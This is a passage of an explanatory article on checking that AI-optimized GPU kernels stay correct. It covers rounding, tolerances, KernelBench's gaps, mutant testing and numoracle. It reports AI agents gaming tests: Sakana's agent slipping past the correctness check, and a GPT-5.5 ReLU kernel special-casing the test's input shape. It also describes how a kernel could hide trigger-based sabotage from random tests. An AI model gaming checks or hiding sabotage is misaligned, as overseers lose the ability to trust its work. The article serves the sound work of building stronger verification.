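# Translation validation and equivalence checking for AI-optimized code and GPU kernels

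## What it means for rewritten code to do the same thing

Equivalence checking means deciding whether two programs return the same output for every valid input. Computer scientists have studied it for more than half a century. Translation validation applies it to optimizers. After each rewrite, a checker compares the new program with the old one, without assuming that the optimizer is correct. For decades the optimizer was usually a compiler, but now it is often an AI agent, and the programs it rewrites include the ones that train and run AI models.

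Suppose an engineer gives an agent some GPU code, and a few hours later the agent returns a version that runs a fifth faster. Someone must then decide whether to use it to train or serve a model. The new code may share almost no lines with the old, and if it is wrong, it may well finish without an error message.

Several laboratories already make this decision for code in production. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the agent a core component of the company's infrastructure. The agent in Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) searches through hundreds of candidate programs for each task. It raised the inference throughput of one advertising model by over 60% and the training throughput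 of another by over 25%. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol autonomously rewrote the company's production kernels, and that this and the model's other kernel work cut serving costs by 20%.

These companies describe their correctness checks more briefly than their speedups, and the checks differ. Meta mentions "bitwise accuracy against reference implementations" and a tool that validates numerical correctness against PyTorch. OpenAI names FpSan, a tool that compares the algebra of two programs and ignores rounding. A rewrite can pass one of these checks and fail another because of how GPUs divide up work and round numbers.

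### Kernels, threads and barriers

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU across thousands of threads and computes one operation, or several fused together. Most people who build models write in PyTorch, a Python library for computing with tensors (arrays of numbers), and never see the kernels. A kernel library underneath PyTorch picks which kernel to run based on the shape of the tensors, the number format and the model of GPU, and it may compile a new kernel on the spot.

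A wrong kernel can corrupt the text a model generates without raising an error, and many models may share that kernel. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) classified 300 resolved issue reports from seven widely used libraries. In 218 of them, the software failed to install or build, or crashed, which a user notices at once. Another 53, or 17.67%, concerned incorrect functionality. The sample cannot show how many wrong results went unnoticed, because it includes only reported issues.

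*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU runs a kernel. The CPU launches the kernel as a grid of thread blocks, each with 128 to 1,024 threads grouped into warps of 32. Each thread has private registers. The threads in a block also share a scratchpad called shared memory, which holds 48 to 256 kilobytes depending on the GPU. All blocks can access the much larger global memory. A typical block copies its part of the input from global into shared memory, does its arithmetic there and in registers, and writes its part of the output back to global memory.

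Softmax makes a convenient example. It turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the attention mechanism of language models depends on it. For scores x₁ to xₙ, the i-th output is e^(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the e^(xⱼ). A reference, meaning the simple, trusted implementation against which people compare a rewrite, takes three lines of PyTorch:

```python
def softmax_reference(x):
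    e = torch.exp(x)
    return e / e.sum()
```

A simple GPU version for four scores uses four threads. Thread i computes e^(xᵢ) and writes it into an array in shared memory. The threads then wait at a barrier, an instruction that no thread may pass until every thread in the block has reached it. After the barrier, each thread adds up the array and divides its own entry by the total.

Without the barrier, this kernel has a data race. Thread 0 may read thread 1's entry before thread 1 has written it, and the total then includes whatever the memory held before. Whether this happens depends on timing, so a racy kernel can pass many test runs. It can also work on one generation of hardware or software and break on the next. Driscoll and colleagues cite a well-known GPU programming tutorial whose code relies on threads in a warp staying in step, which NVIDIA's CUDA platform stopped guaranteeing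 after version 9.0. Barriers slow a kernel down, so a search that optimizes for speed will favour candidates with fewer of them.

### Rounding and the order of addition

GPUs hold most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that holds its digits. More exponent bits give a wider range and more fraction bits give finer precision. Four formats come up constantly:

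| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The hardware rounds the exact result of each basic operation to a nearby number that the format can hold, normally the nearest one. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error of one rounding. Unless the result overflows or is extremely small, the computed value equals the exact value times (1 + δ), where δ lies between −u and u.

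bf16 has the range of fp32 with only two or three decimal digits of precision. fp16 has somewhat more precision and a far smaller range. TF32 is an oddity, because programs do not normally store numbers in it. NVIDIA's matrix units can take fp32 inputs, keep 10 of their 23 fraction bits, multiply, and add up the products in fp32. A program can therefore declare every tensor as fp32 and still multiply with roughly the precision of fp16.

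Rounding breaks a law of ordinary algebra. For real numbers, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), the property known as associativity. Floating-point addition lacks it. Around 10⁸, neighbouring fp32 numbers lie 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds straight back to 10⁸. It follows that in fp32

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Both answers are what correctly working hardware should return.

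Fast kernels often run into this because they change the reduction order, the order in which a program adds up many numbers. A simple loop adds the numbers one at a time on a single thread. To use thousands of threads, a kernel gives each thread a share of the numbers, then combines the partial sums in pairs until one remains. *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, a 2026 post by one of the developers of the tool OpenAI uses, gives this rewrite as an example of one that changes a program's results.

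Matrix multiplication has the same property. Each output is a long sum of products, and a fast kernel cuts the matrices into tiles small enough for shared memory. If the tiles split the summed dimension, their size partly determines the reduction order. The order also depends on how the matrix unit adds products internally. The programmer may not control any of this. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the compiler and the mapping onto the hardware determine the structure of the additions, and therefore the exact bits of the result.

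Changing the order of floating-point additions usually changes the result only slightly, but the difference can be large. Suppose a program adds 1,024 ones in bf16. If it adds them one at a time, the total stops at 256, because bf16 cannot represent 257 and rounds it back to 256. Adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, gives exactly 1,024. Kernels generally avoid this error by keeping running totals in fp32. As the example shows, a rewrite can differ from its reference because the reference is less accurate.

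### Three senses of "the same"

Bitwise equality is the strictest standard in common use. Two programs meet it if they return the same bits on the same input. It requires no judgement about how much error is acceptable, and a tester can check any one input by comparing the two outputs in memory.

Bitwise equality also rules out most of the rewrites that people want. Driscoll and colleagues observe that optimized kernels are almost never bitwise equal to their reference, since most optimizations reorder arithmetic when they spread work over threads. *Symbolic Crosschecking of Floating-Point and SIMD Code*, an earlier study of vectorized CPU programs, likewise starts from the premise that floating-point values match reliably only when essentially the same operations produced them. Meta's "bitwise accuracy" is a reasonable requirement for rewrites that move data differently but leave the arithmetic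 alone, or where the reference already adds in the same order as the new kernel. Bitwise equality also requires each program to produce the same bits on every run, which many kernels do not, because timing or batch size can change the order of their sums.

Two programs are equivalent over the reals if they compute the same mathematical function when every operation is exact, with no rounding. This definition is useful for code such as FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel that restructures the softmax computation. It goes through the scores once, keeping the largest score so far, m, and a running total of e^(xⱼ − m). Whenever it finds a larger score, it rescales the total to match. At the end it divides e^(xᵢ − m) by the total. The factor e^(−m) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so over the reals this is the same function as the three-line reference,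 although the two produce different bits in floating point.

A kernel can be equivalent over the reals and still overflow or lose most of its digits. For four scores of 100, softmax should return 0.25 in each position. But e^100 is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for fp32, so the plain version computes infinity divided by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"). FlashAttention's version subtracts 100 from each score first and returns 0.25. If an agent "simplified" the second version into the first, the change would still be valid over the reals. So would a change from fp32 to bf16, because exact arithmetic has no number formats.

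FpSan, a tool in the GPU kernel language Triton, tests for something close to this second sense. It replaces floating-point operations with integer operations that wrap around at a power of two and obey the laws of algebra exactly. Two kernels with the same algebra should then return identical bits, whatever order they add in. *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan* proves this for programs that only add, subtract, multiply and take exponentials, in a sequence that does not depend on the input values. The proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, a problem in number theory that was unsolved when the post appeared. A mismatch means that the algebra differs, while a match on the tested inputs is good evidence but not proof that it is the same.

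According to the tool's documentation, Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*, FpSan does not model rounding, infinities or NaN. It treats conversions between fp16 and bf16 as lossless, although in practice they can lose precision or range. It also does not replace a check for races.

Agreement within a tolerance is what most tests measure. An output o passes against a reference value r if

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol · |r|,

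where atol is an absolute allowance and rtol one that grows with the size of the reference value. This sense does take rounding into account, since it compares the numbers that the two programs actually return. Its weakness is that it cannot tell a rounding difference from a small mistake. Driscoll and colleagues mention a kernel that omits a clipping step, the operation that caps values at some limit. On some test inputs the results look acceptable, yet the omission lowers the accuracy of the model.

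A tolerance that is too large relative to the outputs can accept a kernel that is entirely wrong. With atol and rtol both set to 0.01, for example, a softmax kernel applied to 10,000 roughly equal scores passes even if it returns zero everywhere, because each correct output is only about 0.0001. A tolerance that is too small rejects correct kernels because they add numbers in a different order. Agreement within a tolerance is also not transitive. If kernel B passes against A, and C passes against B, C may still fail against A. An agent that improves a kernel over hundreds of rounds should therefore compare every candidate with the original reference, not with the previous winner.

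The three senses do not form a simple ranking from strong to weak. The two sums of 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸ are equal over the reals, but in fp32 one returns 0 and the other 1, a difference no sensible tolerance accepts. The fp32 programs max(x, 10⁸) and max(x, 10⁸) + 1 return identical bits for every number x, though over the reals they always differ by 1. Equivalence in one sense therefore does not guarantee equivalence in the others. Triton advises developers to check a kernel's structure with FpSan and its floating-point behaviour with ordinary numerical tests.

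Some methods are designed to combine two of the senses. *RESOLVE* (2026) reduces each of two kernels to a simpler program and tests that the simpler program returns the same bits as the original. It then proves that both simpler programs approximate the same function over the reals. One of the proof's rules is that if the floating-point numbers x and y approximate the reals r and s, then their floating-point sum approximates r + s. This rule can relate two kernels whose output bits differ, but it does not bound the error.

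### What a verdict rests on

A check in any of the three senses also has a scope, which can be the inputs someone tried, every input of a given shape, or every input of any shape. "Bitwise equal on five random inputs" and "equivalent over the reals for all inputs of this size" are both useful, and neither implies the other.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a certificate to be valid but is not itself proved. For a tolerance test, this includes the reference, the choice of inputs, the script that compares the outputs and the GPU that ran the test. For a proof, it includes the software that produced or checked the proof, and every step between the program in the proof and the program that runs. Volta, the checker that Driscoll and colleagues built, reads PTX, NVIDIA's documented assembly-like language. A closed NVIDIA tool later turns PTX into the code that the GPU executes,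 so anyone who relies on Volta's result also relies on that tool. The reference is part of the trusted base in every such comparison, because a faithful rewrite reproduces any bug in the reference.

The de Bruijn criterion keeps the trusted base small by requiring that a small independent program be able to check a proof, whoever or whatever found it. It is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath project began to check mathematical proofs by computer in the late 1960s. The search for the proof can be long, opaque and full of false starts, because only the checker has to be right. This suits AI agents well, since the same model can write a kernel and the proof that it is correct without anyone having to trust the model.

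The checker confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as written, but an engineer can easily state a theorem other than the one they needed. *RESOLVE* points out that verification tools often allow a specification that covers only safety, not the values a kernel computes. Two kernels can both provably satisfy such a specification and still return unrelated numbers. Someone still has to read the theorem to see which sense of "the same" it uses, and for which inputs.

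## KernelBench: testing generated kernels on sample inputs

The easiest way to check a rewritten kernel is to run it on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the reference's, within a tolerance. Much of the published work on AI-written kernels relies on this check, often using the same benchmark, KernelBench.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can speed up 250 PyTorch programs. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a softmax or a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer would fuse into one kernel, and Level 3 has 50 whole model architectures. The language model reads each program and the function that generates its inputs, then writes a replacement program that may include custom GPU code. The benchmark runs both programs on five random inputs of one fixed shape, compares the outputs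 and measures the speedup.

Developers use this test to rank models, and *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they now also use it as the reward when they train models to write kernels. If the test has a gap, training can reward a model for exploiting it.

Ouyang and colleagues defended the choice of five inputs with an experiment on 100 generated kernels. Fifty kernels passed all five tests, and the same fifty passed all 100 tests. Nineteen returned wrong values every time. The rest crashed, failed to compile or returned outputs of the wrong shape. Testing on five inputs therefore seemed to catch as many faulty kernels as testing on 100 would.

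But all 100 inputs came from the same distribution, and some mistakes don't show up on any input from it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two examples. One task computed the mean of a softmax, which is the same for every input because softmax outputs always add up to 1. Another computed relu(x − 2), which is always zero if x lies between 0 and 1, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The study also took three generated kernels for each Level 1 task, asked a language model to write tests for possible flaws, and checked those tests by hand. It concluded that KernelBench overestimated the correctness rate by 31%.

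### Two versions, two tolerances

Papers disagree about KernelBench's error tolerance, mainly because the benchmark changed. The original version set both atol and rtol to 10⁻². *The FM Agent* (2025), a paper on a system that searches for faster programs, reports tightening this to 10⁻⁴ for its experiments. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), the evaluation group METR filtered out 43 of the benchmark's tasks, some because their outputs were no larger than the 10⁻² tolerance.

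The benchmark's developers responded to these and other complaints in Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. They repaired or replaced many of the tasks and enlarged most of the tensors, because some kernels had finished in microseconds and the measured time was mostly launch overhead. They also added an optional function that draws inputs from several distributions. In this version the tolerance depends on the number format. The code quoted in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) sets it to 10⁻⁴ for fp32 and 10⁻² for fp16 and bf16.

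Some later work mixes the two versions. Du and colleagues use the larger tensors of v0.1 but treat 10⁻² as the official tolerance. Their results therefore come from a looser test than v0.1 applies to fp32 kernels.

### Wrong kernels that pass

The tighter tolerance is still far too loose for some tasks. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, show this with the softmax task in v0.1. The input is a matrix with 4,096 rows of N = 393,216 entries, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every exponential e^(xⱼ) is then at least 1 and less than e, so a row's exponentials add up to at least N, and each correct output satisfies

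yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ) < e/N ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶.

The test accepts any error up to 10⁻⁴. A kernel that fills its output with zeros has an error of at most 7 × 10⁻⁶, so it passes on every input the task can generate, whatever the random seed. The larger tensors in v0.1 made the test more likely to pass incorrect kernels like this, because longer softmax rows have smaller outputs.

Less obvious bugs pass too. Martínez and Sorensen created a data race in a softmax kernel by removing a barrier, and found that the test still accepted it. The test also accepted a kernel that never wrote half of its outputs and one that stored every value one position too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, these last two kernels had errors of 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, which the same tolerance would have rejected.

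NVIDIA's race detector, Racecheck, did flag the kernel without the barrier. But it detects races only in shared memory, and it also reported races in NVIDIA's own matrix multiplication kernels. Martínez and Sorensen suspect those reports were false alarms.

Language models have found the softmax gap without help. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes two generated kernels that passed this task without computing a softmax. The authors also ran a cheating scanner, but it looks for calls to existing libraries, and these kernels made none.

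### Correct kernels that fail

The same test can reject a kernel with no bug in its logic. For another Level 1 task, multiplying a matrix by a vector, Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook solution that computes each output by adding up products from left to right. The test rejected it because one output differed from PyTorch's by 53.5.

They then changed only the addition, using Kahan's compensated summation. This method uses a second variable to store the part of each number lost to rounding, and includes it in the next addition. The largest difference fell to about 0.03.

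Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as "of order one", which would make 53.5 an enormous error. That description cannot be right. Each output is a sum of 2²⁰ products, or about a million. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the benchmark's standard tests, the average product is 1/4 and each output is about 262,000. An error of 53.5 is then only 0.02% of the output. The tolerance at that size is

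10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ × 262,000 ≈ 26,

so the kernel does fail, but only by a factor of two.

Rounding alone explains an error of this size. For the second half of the loop, the running total is above 131,072, where neighbouring fp32 numbers are 1/64 apart. Each addition therefore rounds the new product to a multiple of 1/64, and loses it if it is below 1/128. About one product in 22 is that small. Some other products round up, but not by enough to compensate. By the end of the loop, the average shortfall is roughly 40, with larger errors in the worst rows. The 0.03 error that remains after Kahan summation is only one or two times the gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers.

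This also suggests that PyTorch's answer was more accurate, since it almost matched the compensated sum. The simple kernel is equivalent to the reference over the reals but less accurate, so whether the test was wrong to reject it depends on which of these properties the tester wanted to check.

Five generated matrix multiplications failed for a different reason. They were written in Triton, whose multiplication instruction rounds fp32 inputs to TF32 by default on recent NVIDIA GPUs. They failed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ but would have passed at one between 7.28 × 10⁻⁴ and 9.15 × 10⁻⁴. When Martínez and Sorensen set Triton to use full fp32 multiplication, all five passed, though this setting is much slower.

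No single tolerance can fix both problems. With atol and rtol equal, the test needs a tolerance of about 9 × 10⁻⁴ to accept all five TF32 kernels, but one below 7 × 10⁻⁶ to have any chance of rejecting a softmax kernel that outputs only zeros. A sensible tolerance has to depend on the operation and the inputs, and tools such as numoracle try to calculate one.

### Kernels written to pass the test

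In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent it said had produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. Outside users soon found that some of the results were wrong, and the company withdrew the claims. The agent had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

The way a test manages memory can create such a flaw. According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab, some generated kernels did nothing and still passed, because the benchmark ran the reference first and then read the kernel's output from the same memory, which still held the correct answer. Martínez and Sorensen report that the developers of Kevin, a model trained to write CUDA kernels, dealt with this by running the generated kernel before the reference.

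Sakana AI later published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the tasks' initialization and configuration and uses language models to screen kernels. Turing, a company with its own kernel benchmark, reports that the speedup measured on robust-kbench fell from 3.13× to 1.49× after the developers removed contaminated tasks.

A kernel can also exploit the test's inputs without touching the evaluation code. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for the ReLU task. The task's inputs are all between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the input itself. If the input has the exact shape used in the test, 4,096 rows by 393,216 columns, the kernel returns it unchanged. For any other shape, it runs a correct ReLU. The kernel passed and scored a 374× speedup.

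To expose this kernel's error, a tester has to keep the input shape and change the values, because the kernel gives correct results on other shapes. KernelBench-Verified does this by running each kernel on the original inputs, on the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on the inputs with their signs reversed. The ReLU kernel is wrong by as much as 1.0 on negative inputs.

The new inputs also exposed honest mistakes. GPT-5.5 wrote a normalization kernel that computes variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is exact over the reals, but in floating point it can subtract two nearly equal numbers and lose most of their significant digits. The kernel's error was below 10⁻⁴ on the original inputs, but 0.236 on the larger inputs and 0.089 on the smaller ones.

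Zhang and colleagues also changed the speed comparison. KernelBench timed PyTorch with ordinary fp32 arithmetic, without the setting that lets PyTorch use the much faster TF32 hardware, so a generated kernel could appear fast just by using TF32. KernelBench-Verified turns that setting on for PyTorch.

They tested seven models in May 2026, giving each five attempts per task and no feedback. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels went from faster than PyTorch to slower. Most of that drop came from the fairer baseline:

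- On Level 1, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90×.
- On Level 2, where matrix multiplications take most of the time, the TF32 baseline lowered it from 1.67× to 0.88×. The hidden tests took off only another 0.03×.

Across all seven models, the hidden tests rejected at least one previously accepted kernel on 35 of the 250 tasks. The headline drop to 0.88× therefore mainly reflects how researchers measured speed, and does not mean that most of the fast kernels were wrong.

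KernelBench-Verified uses a tolerance of 10⁻³ for fp32 because its authors expect rounding error in long sums to exceed 10⁻⁴ in some correct kernels. When they tightened the tolerance to 10⁻⁴, GPT-5.5's pass rate on Level 1 fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The speedup rose because the stricter test mostly rejected kernels with long sums, which tended to be slow. Changing the tolerance can therefore alter a speed ranking even if the kernels stay the same.

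Some wrong kernels also passed the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. The models agreed on six suspects, and manual review narrowed these to four. One of the four computes a hinge loss by averaging over a matrix of about a billion entries, but it multiplies each entry by the label for its row when it should use the label for its column. With independent random inputs, the wrong and correct averages typically differ by about 10⁻⁵, so even a test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would miss the bug.

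Another of the four is a more doubtful case. It computes a running product and stops once the product reaches zero, leaving the remaining outputs at zero. This is correct unless an infinity or a NaN appears later in the row.

### How many faults a stronger test catches

To measure how good a test is overall, Du and colleagues used mutants, which are correct programs with one deliberate fault inserted. They started from correct CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and generated 10,303 mutants by rule, for instance by changing a plus to a minus or deleting a barrier. They counted only the 7,384 for which they found a valid input that exposed the fault.

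The official inputs, with a tolerance of 10⁻², missed 16.9% of these mutants. The rate varied greatly with the kind of fault:

| Kind of fault | Mutants | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | a plus changed to a minus |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | rows and columns swapped |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | a tie broken the wrong way |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | the last few elements skipped |
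| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% | a barrier removed |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | a result stored in fp16 |

Boundary faults often survive because the official shapes divide evenly into blocks, so the code for leftover elements never runs. Synchronization faults survive when the threads happen to finish in a harmless order. The precision figure is less alarming than it looks because most of the missed precision faults come from one mutation, which stores a result in fp16. That normally causes a relative error of at most 0.05%, which a test that allows 1% will accept.

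Du and colleagues also used their mutants to compare stronger tests. On a larger set that included whole architectures, KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more faults than the official test, with 4.0 points coming from its new input distributions and 4.5 from its tighter tolerance. It still missed the boundary faults that appear only at other shapes, because it never changes the shape.

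Well-chosen inputs did much better. Two inputs per task, usually one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness, caught 98.0% of the mutants. The researchers had picked those inputs using the same mutants, so they repeated the experiment, choosing inputs with half of the mutants and testing them on the other half. Two inputs per task caught 94.8% of the other half, while five ordinary random inputs caught 82.9%. These figures apply to fairly simple kernels with one inserted fault each. The mutants do not cover the specialized matrix hardware or overlapping memory transfers that the fastest kernels use.

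Inputs that are too extreme can make correct kernels fail the test. In a sum of 4,096 products with mixed signs, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. When Du and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 300, a correct kernel failed because the rounding errors grew with the individual products, while the tolerance depended on the much smaller total.

The same thing happened when they tested a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs. They had rebuilt it from the description in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026). It rejected correct kernels 107 times.

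Sarkar's own version caught all nine faulty kernels and raised no false alarms on 15 correct ones. Unlike KernelBench, it computes the reference in fp64, a format with 52 fraction bits, so that the reference adds almost no rounding error, and it varies the shape, including awkward sizes such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025.

One of the faulty kernels gives correct results for some input sizes and wrong results for others. A GPU often processes a row in a block whose length is a power of two and fills the unused positions with a dummy value. For softmax, the dummy value should be −∞, whose exponential is zero. The faulty kernel uses 0 instead, so every unused position adds to the total. The result is correct for a row of 256 entries, which leaves no positions unused, but wrong for a row of three. The bug appeared in 13 of 30 varied tests and in none of ten tests that used only regular sizes.

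Sarkar wrote the faulty kernels himself, and they may be easier to catch than the paper's title suggests. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran eleven testing strategies on an extended set with ten faulty kernels. All eleven strategies caught all ten, including a simple test with five random inputs and a tolerance of 10⁻², adapted to Sarkar's fp64 reference.

Li and colleagues also tested 838 real AI-generated kernels from three public collections. They ran each kernel on five random inputs, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for fp32. The test accepted 548, rejected 177 and was inconclusive for the other 113. It rejected 95 of the 227 kernels from Sakana AI's archive, although all 227 had passed the company's own check.

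The researchers then ran harder tests on the 548 accepted kernels. For 136 of them, about a quarter, they found an fp32 input on which the kernel and the reference behaved differently. Another 362 had problems only with fp16 or bf16, and nearly all of those failed to run in these formats, which their developers may never have claimed to support.

Not all of the 136 programs contain faulty GPU code. One returned the correct ReLU but overwrote its input, which goes unnoticed if no input is negative. Another, unlike the reference, added 10⁻¹² before taking a square root to avoid dividing by zero. Someone replacing a program in a working system would want to know about both differences, but neither shows that the GPU code computes the wrong function.

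Testing the 838 kernels on 32 random inputs instead of five increased the number found to be incorrect only from 177 to 179. Testing them on a set of 32 inputs that included zeros, very large numbers and unusual boundary elements found 309 incorrect kernels.

A program can also pass a test without running the new code. One of the 838 programs contained a custom kernel for an image model but never called it, and used ordinary PyTorch layers instead. The program passed all 24 of its scored tests. When Li and colleagues changed it to call the custom kernel, the kernel returned an output of the wrong shape.

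Whole models are harder to test than single operations because later layers can hide an earlier mistake. Du and colleagues found that 43.0% of the mutants in whole models survived the official inputs, compared with 25.7% in smaller tasks. Both figures include mutants that may be harmless. The survival rate was 90% for VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, and 11% for ResNet-18, which normalizes its values more often.

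For two architectures, even the reference fails the test. Du and colleagues ran it in both fp32 and fp64, and the two results differed by more than the tolerance, in one case by up to 0.74. Passing or failing those tasks therefore gives no useful information about a kernel.

### Inputs that no test will try

Passing a random test gives some statistical evidence of correctness. If a kernel fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution, the chance that it passes n independent tests drawn from that distribution is (1 − p)ⁿ. Five passes therefore rule out failure rates above about 45% with 95% confidence, and 1,000 passes rule out rates above about 0.3%.

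This guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution. The ReLU kernel that returned its input had a failure rate of zero on the official inputs but was wrong for every negative number. The calculation also assumes that failures depend only on the inputs, which is not true of data races.

Deliberate sabotage is even harder to detect. Martínez and Sorensen note that it is easy to write a softmax kernel that behaves differently only when certain hidden values appear in its input. Suppose the kernel checks whether its first four inputs equal four particular numbers, each with 24 random bits. Random tests would trigger the hidden behavior about once in 2⁹⁶ attempts, or roughly 8 × 10²⁸. Keeping the test inputs secret would not help, because the kernel's author would not need to know them.

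The same argument applies to any finite set of tests that leaves out even one valid input, because some program will pass every test and give the wrong answer on that input. A person or another model might spot the hidden condition by reading the code, but fast kernels are long and hard to read. Martínez and Sorensen conclude that AI-generated kernels should come with machine-checked proofs covering every valid input, and they had coding agents write kernels with such proofs for all 100 Level 1 tasks.

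## numoracle: working out how much error to allow

KernelBench's developers chose their tolerances by hand, as do most people who write kernel tests. PyTorch's comparison function, assert_close, defaults to an rtol of 1.6 × 10⁻² for bf16, 10⁻³ for fp16 and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for fp32, each with an atol of 10⁻⁵. Kernel libraries often override these defaults, sometimes with much looser values. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) cites a test in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, that set both atol and rtol to 0.5. A bf16 test in Liger-Kernel, a library of training kernels, has an atol of 10⁴, which checks very little unless the outputs are far larger than that.

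Shi also searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries for changes to tolerances. A script flagged 125 changes that loosened a tolerance and 70 that tightened one. In a hand-checked sample of 40 of each, 35 loosenings and 25 tightenings were genuine. Applying those rates to all the flagged changes gives about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening. The count does not show why developers made these changes. They may have loosened some tests because a correct kernel kept failing on new hardware, and others because a faulty kernel kept failing.

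Shi's alternative is numoracle, a tool that calculates a separate error limit for each output of a kernel. The limit depends on the input, the number formats and the operations in the reference.

### Why a fixed tolerance fails

A loose tolerance can hide bugs. Du and colleagues found that KernelBench's original tolerance allows relative errors of up to 39% for softmax rows of only 64 entries. The vLLM test with the 0.5 tolerance, which covered kernels for Mamba2, also missed a real bug. Mamba2 is a type of model layer that carries a running state along a sequence and processes the sequence in chunks. The bug was a wrong memory offset that corrupted the output when a sequence with an existing state began partway through a long chunk.

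But the tolerance may not have been the main problem. The test checked only one head and channel of the output, and it never ran bf16 with several sequences batched together. When Shi replayed the bug on inputs that trigger it, the old test's tolerance caught it in 75 of 80 runs. The developers fixed the bug, widened the test's coverage and cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01. Another bug in the same code still survived until a later release.

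A fixed tolerance can also reject a kernel for being more accurate than the reference. Kernel tests usually run the PyTorch reference in the same low-precision format as the kernel, and PyTorch may round more often along the way. For one output of a Liger kernel in bf16, Shi compared both with an fp64 calculation:

| Source | Value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| fp64 calculation | 0.00146491 | |
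| Liger kernel | 0.00146484 | 0.005% |
| PyTorch in bf16 | 0.0018158 | 24% |

The default tolerance rejects the Liger kernel here. It rejected 24% of all the runs of correct Liger kernels in Shi's study.

Finally, a correct kernel's error depends on its input. When the terms of a sum nearly cancel, the relative error can grow without limit. Normalization layers also magnify rounding errors when they divide by a small number. LayerNorm divides each row of numbers by its standard deviation, which is small when the row is nearly constant, and RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square, which is small when the row is nearly zero.

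Shi measured this for the backward pass of RMSNorm, which computes gradients for training. Correct kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows close to zero. Using 0.125 for both makes the test 20 times too loose on ordinary inputs.

### How rounding errors add up in a sum

Most of the error in a matrix multiplication comes from long dot products, so error analysis usually starts there. Let s = Σxᵢyᵢ be the exact dot product of two vectors of length n, and ŝ the value a kernel computes. Each multiplication and each addition introduces a factor (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u. Whatever the reduction order, each product passes through at most n roundings: its own multiplication and up to n − 1 additions. As long as nu < 1, a product of n such factors differs from 1 by at most

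γₙ = nu / (1 − nu),

and so

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ · Σ|xᵢyᵢ|.

The sum on the right uses absolute values, so cancellation does not make it smaller. An rtol sets a tolerance proportional to the size of the result, which cancellation can shrink, so it is a poor fit for sums with mixed signs.

The bound is safe but usually far too large. To reach it, every rounding error would have to be as large as possible and push the total the same way. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, assume that rounding errors are independent and average to zero. They then behave like the steps of a random walk. After n steps of length u, the typical distance from the start is about √n·u, much less than nu. Under this assumption, Higham and Mary prove that γₙ can give way to

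γ̃ₙ(λ) = exp(λ√n·u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√n·u,

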